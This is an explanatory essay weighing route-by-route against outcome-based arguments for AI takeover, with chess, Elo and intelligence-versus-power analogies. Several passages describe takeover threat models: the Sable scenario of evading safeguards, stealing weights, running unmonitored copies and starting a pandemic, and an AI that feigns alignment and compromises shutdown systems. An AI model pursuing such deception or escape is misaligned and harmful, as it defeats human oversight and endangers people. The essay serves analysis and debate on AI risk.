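# Should AI takeover arguments be judged by their practical steps or by general claims about superintelligence?

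## The dispute and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's important decisions against human wishes, and people cannot regain control. Some researchers expect any AI far more intelligent than humans to take over unless its builders first solve the alignment problem, which means learning to give such a system goals compatible with human ones. Others doubt that intelligence alone would let a machine defeat a whole civilisation. The two sides disagree partly about AI itself and partly about what would count as a good reason to believe that an AI could take over.

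The dispute over method appears in an exchange that recurs on forums about AI risk. Someone says that a superintelligent AI would kill humanity or strip it of power, and a doubter asks how. The believer replies that the specific means don't matter, since an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. Occasionally a believer does describe a scenario, perhaps one involving microscopic self-replicating machines. The doubter explains why such machines would be hard to build and is told that he has missed the point.

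In 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several well-known sceptics asked in print how AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, wrote that the causal story from a training run for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to the death of all life had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could imagine an ending to that story, but he could just as easily imagine one in which GPT-5 saved the world, and he did not see why the first should be a thousand or a million times likelier. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, said that he had read the doomsayers and found no pathway from AI to extinction. The economics writer Noah Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, wrote that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had "no plausible mechanism" for ending humanity.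 He listed six ways in which humanity could die out quickly (nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots, environmental catastrophe) and asked how a chatbot could bring about each one. He argued, for example, that a chatbot might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but only by repeating what they could find through a determined search of the literature.

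Quoted on their own, these remarks seem broader than they were. Smith was talking only about language models. He granted that an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do everything humans can do, might kill us all, and he agreed that nobody can predict a mind much smarter than their own. Aaronson was talking about particular training runs. OpenAI has since released both of the models he named, and humanity has survived, but that result does not bear on the opposing claim. The best-known statement of that claim is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. In his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a hypothetical system smarter than humanity collectively,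 not any system that exists today.

Smith partly changed his mind in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), where he admitted overlooking in 2023 that code is a language too, so a language model can write and run software as well as talk to people. He added starvation as a seventh way people could die, because software runs the tractors, harvesters and food-processing plants of the developed world, and AI will soon write most of that software. He ranks starvation below his chief fear, an engineered pandemic that a human terrorist sets off with an AI's help. No company has a monopoly on AI, he reasons, so people could probably use a second system to repair what the first had broken. Both camps can draw support from this. Smith is a careful writer, but his list missed an item he now thinks he should have seen, which believers say always happens with such lists. However, he worked out what to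 fear most, and why, by naming mechanisms.

### Superintelligence, takeover, extinction

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition covers only thinking, so anyone who uses it still has to argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity despite physical barriers, slow experiments and military resistance. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If that includes achieving goals against opposition, a superintelligence would defeat humanity almost by definition, and the open question is whether anyone could build one.

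Definitions of takeover differ mostly in which borderline cases they include. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems that choose to completely disempower the humans trying to control them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, uses a stricter definition. The AIs must have gone egregiously against their developers' intentions, must not answer to any other group of humans, and must seize effectively all power by some means other than deals with people that the AIs largely honour. The last condition excludes a world in which humans sold their power and received the agreed price. A coup by people using an obedient AI would not count either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats such a coup as a separate danger that success in alignment might make worse, since an AI that reliably does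 what its owners want could help them subjugate everyone else.

Extinction is the death of every human. It may follow a takeover, but a takeover could also leave people alive but powerless. *Misalignment or misuse?* counts both outcomes among the catastrophes a takeover might bring, along with a lasting loss of humanity's control over its own future. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, the wider term "existential risk" also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and some kinds of permanent dystopia.

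The difference matters because evidence against extinction need not be evidence against takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, uses the bombing of Rotterdam as an example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its reply to a RAND Corporation study of whether AI could kill every human being. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in the city, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants, and the Netherlands then surrendered. Even if an analyst had correctly shown that no air force of 1940 could kill all the Dutch, that would not have shown whether the Netherlands could hold out. The Observatory adds that an AI in full control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace, so a study of sudden killing may miss the more likely order of events.

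The comparison mostly ends there. Foreign armies that were still fighting freed the Dutch five years later, whereas a full takeover requires that no such rescue be possible. Someone who wants to show that an AI could take over therefore has to show more than that it could force a surrender, but doesn't have to show that it could kill everyone.

A route is one particular sequence of steps by which a takeover could happen, and a scenario is a written description of a route. Yudkowsky and Soares give three chapters of their book to a scenario about an AI called Sable. As Kraus summarises it, Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and finally invents self-replicating microscopic factories. A writer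 can offer such a story as an illustration, as proof that at least one route exists, or as a forecast, and a fair reader judges it accordingly. An implausible step ruins a forecast but does less harm to an illustration. According to The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares go out of their way to say that they do not expect this particular scenario.

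### Existence, motive and success

The prediction that AI will take over combines at least three claims: someone will build a powerful enough AI, it will want control or be ordered to seize it, and it will succeed if it tries. A person can accept one of these and reject another, as the reviewer for The Argument does. She grants that a true superintelligence with long-term plans of its own could defeat us, and compares human schemes for containing it to five-year-olds plotting a raid on the cookies. She remains uncertain whether it would seek control. She bets that current projects will produce systems that are superhuman in some respects but fall well short of a general superintelligence.

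People often shift between asking whether an AI would want to take over and whether it could, without noticing the change. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Much of his case concerned motive. He argued that knowledge tends to improve an agent's goals along with its abilities, and that a machine versed in all of moral philosophy would be unlikely to care only for paperclips. Even if he is right, that has no bearing on whether such a machine could win. He also objected that the causal story has gaps. That objection does concern whether a takeover could succeed, so believers who respond with arguments about motive have not answered it.

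People who ask "how exactly" an AI would take over are mainly asking whether it could succeed, and some of the fiercest opponents in the dispute agree to argue over that question. Michael Vermeer of RAND wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team "asked only whether it could succeed". The Existential Risk Observatory rejected the team's conclusions but praised this choice, because it held that the danger is plainly there once an AI is capable of taking over, since either a misaligned AI or a malicious human could supply the motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, states that capability is not sufficient for a loss of control, since a system must also have a propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions. It accepts that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AIs deserve fewer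 restrictions, but finds it very uncertain how common such motives are and whether the people who hold them could act on them.

A little probability theory keeps the three questions apart. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has occurred; mathematicians write P(A | B) for the chance of A given B. The chance that both happen is the chance of B multiplied by the chance of A given B, so that

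P(takeover) = P(existence) × P(attempt | existence) × P(success | existence and attempt).

The dispute over method concerns the last factor, which can be high even when the product is low. For example, someone can believe without contradiction that nobody will ever build a superintelligence and that one would be sure to win if it were built.

Redwood Research, for example, roughly guesses that if AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. If the chance of a takeover were 20 percent (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance of extinction through a takeover would be 5 percent, so quoting the 25 percent alone would overstate the danger fivefold. Redwood also guesses that most of the 25 percent comes from what happens after the takeover, with about 15 percentage points from an industrial expansion that destroys human habitats as a by-product and only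 about 5 from killing during the takeover itself.

The factors depend on one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a misaligned AI that pretends to share its makers' goals during and after training because it expects a better opportunity later. By the time anyone finds out, it may have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Such an AI attempts a takeover only when the odds are good, so an attempt would be more likely to succeed than one made at an arbitrary time. Strong defences would then work partly by deterring attempts.

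### Two ways of judging whether an AI could win

An outcome argument concludes that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, without giving the steps by which it would win. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a typical example from four speakers that includes no specific weapon or foothold. They reason that AI passes human-level intelligence, and that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest its power, which leaves them open to manipulation and catastrophe.

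Its best defenders would argue more carefully that a superintelligence, though bound by the laws of physics, would plan, invent and persuade better than any human group, and that the world holds many possibilities humans have not yet discovered. They would therefore expect it to reach its goal even though nobody can list its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They expect so wide a gap because electronic switches work far faster than neurons and an AI could copy itself in minutes. They also discuss means. The online supplement to their book, in its *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists among the subjects of the chapter "We'd Lose" how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. But they deny that their conclusion depends on any one route.

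Someone who assesses a takeover argument step by step lists what an AI would have to do and judges how feasible each item is. A sensible assessor does not demand the AI's exact plan in advance, but does ask for at least one route without an unexplained leap, or for an account of the tasks that many routes share. Nor does a sensible assessor assume that the verdict will be reassuring; Smith went through the possibilities twice and was more frightened the second time. Smith's example of a shared task is controlling the whole chain of the AI's own production, from mines and chip factories to the robots that work in them. An AI would need that control before it could safely dispense with human beings, and robotics is still too rudimentary for it. Kraus draws practical advice from the same kind of inspection. If Sable has to steal its weights, companies can guard the weights better; if it needs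 a biological laboratory, laboratories can tighten their security; and cheap language models can search a suspect system's memory and messages for signs of a plot.

Defenders of the outcome argument think that judging takeover arguments by their practical steps mistakes the limits of the assessor's imagination for limits on the AI. The Existential Risk Observatory accused RAND's researchers of trying to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than themselves, and of giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three means of killing they studied. An assessor who rules out every route on a list may still have learned little about the routes the list omits.

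The opposite complaint is that people use the word "superintelligence" in place of evidence. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He doubts that an AI, especially one only moderately smarter than people, could quickly invent self-replicating factories, and he thinks it might have to contend with billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of humans. If people arguing that AI will take over identify no obstacles, they also give governments and laboratories nothing in particular to strengthen. Yudkowsky and Soares do conclude from their argument that all work that could lead to superintelligence should stop under an international treaty. They consider this the only advice that fits the danger, but Kraus thinks less drastic measures could also prove valuable, particularly if alignment turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

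## Predicting the outcome without knowing the steps

The premises of the outcome argument are that an AI is better than humanity at choosing actions in nearly every domain that matters, that it is in conflict with us, and that it does not start from a hopeless position. A further premise is that the real world is so complicated that better choices continue to bring an advantage. The conclusion is that the AI will probably win, by a route that nobody can name beforehand.

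In 2023 a blogger who could not understand why people doubted this conclusion ran a series of Twitter polls to find out where they disagreed. He asked respondents to assume that an AI smarter and much faster than humans was loose on the internet, could copy itself wherever it found computing power, and aimed to kill everyone. He ruled out self-improvement and new science, so the AI would have to earn money, hire people and use each gain in power to get more. He thought humanity would already have lost once such an AI was loose with enough resources to acquire more. But he thought the AI would also have to stop other superintelligences from existing, and that this step was really difficult. Some 48.6 percent of respondents thought it probably couldn't do this, while 43.7 percent thought it could. He agreed that if rivals existed, they could fight back and the contest would be fair. The argument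 as people usually state it therefore depends on the unstated assumption that no AI of comparable ability stands in the way.

Defenders of the argument think a superhuman AI could win from a very weak starting position. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from an online AI alignment reference written largely by Yudkowsky, compares such an AI to a Go program that could give the best human player a two-stone start and still win. It suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. These examples illustrate what proponents expect of intelligence, but they are not evidence that an AI could do these things. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats a smaller, real example from the book. A language model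 called Truth Terminal asked on X for money to hire a server, and donations from its audience left it holding more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that a chatbot can attract money, at least from people who are happy to give it and do not oppose the chatbot.

The last premise, that the AI is in conflict with us, is simply assumed, because the argument concerns only whether an attempt would succeed.

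### Less sure of the moves, surer of the result

The step from better choices to victory depends on an idea named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Early in his career, Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that all writers face this problem with characters smarter than themselves.

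Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. In Vingean uncertainty, an observer of a more capable agent becomes less confident about what the agent will do and more confident about how things will end.

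Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, treats the unpredictability of a smarter agent as a formal impossibility result. The reasoning about Deep Blue rules out only exact and complete prediction. A weak player can often predict that a champion will recapture a queen, and people might likewise predict some of what a superintelligence would need to do.

You can be confident of a game's result without being able to predict the moves, even though the moves determine the result. In a thought experiment from Arbital, you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea, you give each 5 percent. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might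 well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief that Deep Blue plays well is therefore knowledge that your move forecasts don't include.

In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, Yudkowsky recalls that professionals watching Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016 thought some of its moves were mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, but the program's objective was only to win, and it won the match. A surprising move is poor evidence of skill by itself, though, because a beginner also makes moves that nobody expects. Observers can reasonably read AlphaGo's strange moves as brilliant only if they already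 have reason to think it is a stronger player than they are.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what those grounds could be. He says he is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, and would make the same guesses about both. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it predicts that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive if he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to drive there, and knows the city.

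A passenger usually takes the driver's knowledge of the city for granted because people drive to airports every day. If a friend proposed driving to a place that nobody had ever reached, the passenger would know just as much about the friend's intentions and general competence, but would have much less reason to expect to arrive.

### Where the reasoning fails

Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a game in which superior intelligence gives no advantage. An ordinary adult who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw against even a perfect player, and can understand all of that player's moves. The outcome argument therefore applies only to what Yudkowsky and others call rich domains, settings too complicated for the weaker side to know the best play.

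*Rich domain*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich if it meets two conditions. The space of possible strategies must be too large and irregular for us to search out all the best ones, and what we know about how the domain works must not let us easily put firm limits on what a player could achieve. The entry's examples run in order from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to tic-tac-toe played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

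Tic-tac-toe appears twice in that list because a real game has options that the rules leave out. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* jokingly describes a program that cannot win on the board, so it uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess can also bribe the referee, drug the other player, or move a piece while nobody is looking. A person who feels sure that an AI has few options has usually described the AI's situation too narrowly.

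An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all its options, so it can surprise them. Arbital points out that even a program less competent than a human could do this by searching parts of a problem that humans find hard to handle, and that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. These anecdotes are therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming strategically superior.

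The condition has a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that people do not know. Suppose someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold water from a nearby river over surfaces in the rooms, even if he had not thought of it himself. If he saw only an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner, he would not recognise it as a solution, because he would not know the physics needed to see why it works. Arbital concludes that an agent might win by means that we had not imagined and would not understand even if we glimpsed them beforehand.

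This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have ruled out every route, but a weaker reason to believe that a route exists. The same 11th-century householder would have been equally baffled by a sketch of a perpetual-motion machine, which cannot work, and he could not have told which of the two sketches was the sound one. If we are in his position with a superintelligence, we cannot confidently set an upper limit on its powers, but we also cannot infer from our bafflement that they are enormous. Even with the correct sketch, he would have needed a compressor, a refrigerant and a supply of electricity to cool anything.

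A problem can be too complex for a superintelligence as well as for a person. According to Arbital, the key premise is that more computing power yields improvements on the best current solution. Arbital contrasts this with a problem whose only good solution is a single peak in a perfectly flat valley. A searcher on the flat gets no hint of which way to go, and the problem is far too large for a person or a superintelligence to check every possibility, so the superintelligence might do no better than the person. The claim that the world is rich therefore has two parts. The first is about human ignorance and is easy to accept. The second is that extra thinking keeps producing better results, which needs evidence for each kind of task. When proponents have put a figure on the first part, it has been modest. In one working version of the premise, people are asked to assume at least a one-in-three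 chance that a superintelligence with many options would be cognitively uncontainable.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use simpler vocabulary for a general audience, calling some predictions "easy calls" and others "hard calls". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in his review of the book that hard calls concern details that small variations could change drastically, while easy calls concern the endpoint at which a system will settle whichever path it takes. The book's easy call is that a superintelligence would kill people. Adler lists three hard calls that Yudkowsky and Soares decline to make: when someone will build a superintelligence, by what technical method, and through what steps it would kill people.

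Their main illustration, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the cube will almost certainly have melted. Likewise, nobody knows which numbers you will pick in tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you will not win. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

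We can predict that an ice cube will melt and that Stockfish, the leading chess program, will win without knowing the steps, but for different reasons. Ice melts because nearly every path open to its molecules ends in melted ice. Most sequences of legal chess moves do not end in a win for Stockfish, but it searches for the ones that do. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* arrived at this distinction while arguing about pinball. One objected that we also know a pinball will drop into the hole, even though its path is hard to calculate and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that if you knew the odds of each bounce, you could work out where the ball would end up without assuming that it was trying to get anywhere. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not tell you that he wins, because you would need to know that he is trying to win.

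If an AI victory is an easy call, that is because the AI, like Stockfish, can find and follow favourable paths, even if they are rare. The near-certainty about the ice cube comes from counting molecular arrangements, and nobody has made a comparable count of the ways a conflict with an AI could go. A forum *Book Review* quotes another of the book's easy calls, which starts from noticing that the laws of physics appear to permit something. That helps to show that someone could build a superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether the superintelligence would win.

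A little arithmetic shows why someone can be confident of the end while doubting every particular path to it. Suppose there are 500 routes to a takeover, described finely enough that only one of them can actually happen. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, so if each route has a probability of 0.18 percent, then

P(some route succeeds) = 500 × 0.0018 = 0.90.

A sceptic who examined the routes one at a time could correctly give each less than one chance in 500, yet be badly wrong if he concluded that a takeover was unlikely.

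The sum is correct, but the total depends on the 0.18 percent. If the true figure were 0.018 percent, the total would be 9 percent, and nobody can tell which figure is right by reading a description of a route. A person who writes down 0.18 percent has probably started with 90 percent and divided by 500. Dividing an event into more versions does not make it more probable. A commenter on the political writer Richard Hanania's website gave the example of a random falling brick, which could kill you in perhaps infinitely many ways, though you are still very unlikely to die that way.

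The result also changes if the routes are independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.0018)^500, or about 59 percent. That figure is right only if a failure has no bearing on later attempts. The same commenter on Hanania's site compared AI risk to a coin that may be biased. The more often it comes up tails, the less likely heads becomes on the next toss, because the run of tails suggests that the coin favors tails. Similarly, if a hundred takeover attempts had failed, there would be some reason to think that the remaining 400 faced a common obstacle.

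### Elo ratings and the missing record

In chess, the confidence that the stronger player will win has a number attached to it. The Elo system, devised by the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes the scoring convention, in which a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, which could mean 98 wins and two draws over a hundred games. The actual gap between machine and human is about this size. In November 2026 one widely used list rated Stockfish at about 3650, and the highest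 rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That difference of 768 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.988.

Stockfish can dominate like this without being perfect. The discussion of the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves long. Humans can solve them because every move is forced, but the computer has too many branches to search. Such weaknesses rarely save a human opponent from losing an ordinary game. Finding tasks at which an AI is worse than people therefore does not show that people would beat it overall.

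An Elo gap only summarizes expected results. Princeton CITP illustrates this with an alternative scale, made by exponentiating everyone's rating, which predicts the same scores from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Steady progress on the Elo scale looks like exponential growth on the alternative scale, and game results can't be used to determine which is the true measure of chess ability. Saying that a superintelligence would be 800 Elo points above humanity in a conflict therefore restates the claim that it would score 99 percent against us, without giving any reason to believe it.

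Chess predictions can be trusted because they rest on a record of past games. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that nobody needs to know how Kasparov wins, because his past games show that he can beat ordinary masters. Players earn their ratings over many games, which all start from the same position under the same rules and end with a result that both sides accept. The gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is harder to measure, because humans and programs are rated mainly on games against their own kind, and the two rating lists may not match. Programs are clearly ahead, though, since they have been beating top players for about twenty years.

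A conflict between AI and humanity would have no such record and no fixed rules. An essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory objects to describing the conflict as a battle that the AIs win through superior abilities, on the grounds that humans, unlike chess players, "can and will use all the tools" they have. For example, a government could consult one AI about how to stop another, whereas a chess player who consulted Stockfish during a game would be cheating. The openness of the real world, which defenders cite as a source of options for the AI, therefore gives its opponents options too.

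One of the defenders' several answers is that people already extend chess results well beyond the recorded games, and are right to. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters agreeing on a single move a day against AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 learned chess from scratch and decisively beat Stockfish. Nobody has held such a match, yet its writer would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero. That seems a sensible bet, but it only extends chess results to a slightly different form of chess, with the same board and the same way of winning.

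*The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeals to the history of automating computational tasks. That history supports the premise that AI can come to choose better actions than humans in one domain after another. It is less direct evidence on whether better choices would defeat an alerted civilisation, because when computers took over tasks such as arithmetic and chess, the people they outperformed were not free to unplug them. The statement also defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. This makes the AI's victory almost true by definition, as does a broad reading of Legg and Hutter's definition.

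Past wars come closer to the kind of contest in question. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Malo Bourgon, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's chief executive, said that a system as far above us as we are above ants could develop technologies we can hardly imagine, which would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to a group with guns meeting a group with swords, and said that the swords always lose. They usually do, though at Isandlwana in 1879 a Zulu army fighting mostly with spears destroyed a British force equipped with rifles, in a war the British went on to win. But the side with guns already had them when the fighting began, so the comparison only covers what would probably happen once an AI had weapons far beyond ours. A doubter may reasonably ask how it would get them while its opponents still controlled the factories.

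Another way to predict the outcome is to look for a frequency in history, but the result depends on which events are counted. One commenter on Hanania's site imagined counting about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, for a rate of zero. He then counted about a dozen occasions on which an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time, for a rate of 100 percent. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and recommend not playing. The commenter concluded that one would need arguments for preferring one base rate to the other, so the dispute still depends on arguments. The second count is also doubtful, because an older species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor, without being defeated by it.

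The record of ambitious humans may be more useful evidence. The blogger who ran the Twitter polls noted that people sometimes gather enough power to try to seize a country, and that they succeed reasonably often. He took this as a sign of how much an AI could do with more speed, skill and coordination. But he was also puzzled that successful takeovers aren't far more common, given how vulnerable the modern world looks to him. His partial explanation was that people are short of time and skill, find it hard to trust their allies, and fear retaliation. He expected an AI to suffer much less from most of these problems. A reader who shared his sense that the world is fragile replied that if a model of the world predicts many more successful power grabs than we see, it has a "giant gaping hole" in it, and anyone who uses it to predict what an AI could do should keep that flaw in mind.

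## Whether greater intelligence means greater power

Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system thinks, while Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals. Someone who switches from the first definition to the second can seem to prove that an AI would win a conflict with humanity when their evidence is only about how well it thinks. They might argue that AI already beats people at one kind of intellectual work after another, so it will probably come to beat us at nearly all of them and will then be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. They might then use Legg and Hutter's definition to claim that a superintelligence is better than humanity at achieving its goals, and conclude that it will get its way if its goals conflict with ours.

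A reader can catch the change by replacing the word with its definition each time it occurs. The middle step then becomes the claim that a system far better than humans at cognitive work could achieve its goals even if all of humanity resisted. This is an empirical claim that may be true or false.

Some recent definitions make the change easy to miss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defines superintelligence as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". If those tasks are like designing vaccines and proving theorems, this is close to Bostrom's definition. If they include overthrowing a government that is fighting back, the definition already includes what the argument has to establish. The paper also stresses that AI's abilities are uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter r in "strawberry", and AI might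 automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes. A system could therefore be far ahead of us on average and still lack some ability that a takeover requires.

Even Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't quite guarantee victory once they write it as a formula. They score an agent π by adding up how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

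V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the score. An agent could therefore score much higher than humanity and still do badly in a complicated environment, such as a world in which its opponents own the computers it runs on. A higher score implies that the agent would defeat humanity only if we also assume that a high average carries over to that contest.

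### Capability and power

The gap between intelligence and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI, and they propose to speak of capability and power instead. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor would be very capable, but it would have little power if it could not order a test or prescribe a drug.

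Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that compares two accounts of how rising capability might lead to a loss of control. In the account they reject, more capable systems more or less inevitably become more powerful. In their own account, institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets. They later wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that rewrote itself to reason twice as well would not gain a factory, a bank account or permission to run a drug trial by doing so.

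The fullest reply comes from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Part of its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the complaint that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which used the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size is also hard to define. A snake might be forty feet long but six inches wide, and a hot air balloon seems to have a negative weight. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein. Anyone predicting what Mozart or the tree shrew will do needs to know which is cleverer.

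The joke refutes the idea that "more intelligent" is meaningless. It is weaker against the distinction between capability and power, because a jumbo jet is larger than the air traffic controller who can keep it on the ground. The reply's better answer to that distinction is that many of the outside limits are decisions by people, such as whether to approve a trial, sign a contract or connect a model to a network, and a sufficiently capable AI might change those decisions. AI Futures Project expects laboratories that have superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If that is right, an AI could overcome an outside limit without changing its own design, by persuading the people who maintain that limit.

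Much then depends on how persuasive an AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which no amount of thinking can remove. AI Futures Project agrees that some tasks have such a limit but sees no reason to place it at the current human record, which its members compare to mistaking the fastest human's running speed for the speed of light. They point out that the best forecasters in 1980 were probably professional pundits, that individual "superforecasters" later beat them, and that teams with statistical tools then did better still.

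Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this history supports them. In their view, human ability comes mostly from tools, including AI, so better AI will also improve the performance of the humans it is compared with. They do not claim that the limit is fixed. Their answer is fair as long as people have AI tools of roughly comparable strength and can trust them. It is much less reassuring if people need to resist the strongest system, or if the tools they would use against it are copies of it.

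### How much skill can make up for

Strong chess players often give weaker opponents odds by starting without some of their own pieces. This lets players measure how large an advantage in resources it takes to offset a difference in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish this way. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which by the Elo formula gave him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it lacked both bishops. When it lacked a rook, he needed some twenty games to get a draw and about thirty more to win once. When it lacked only a knight, he lost every game.

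He tried to avoid large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), he began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18. This raised his advantage from 30 percent to 50 percent and left the computer fewer pieces to set traps with. He concluded that a civilisation with enough of an advantage in resources might beat a much more intelligent AI, especially if it caught the AI early.

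Stockfish was a poor test of this, though, because it assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates nearly every line as lost and has little basis for choosing the one in which a human would go wrong. A few enthusiasts have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program based on neural networks, to play strong humans at odds. Their versions keep the position complicated and avoid exchanges. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, explained that it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four.

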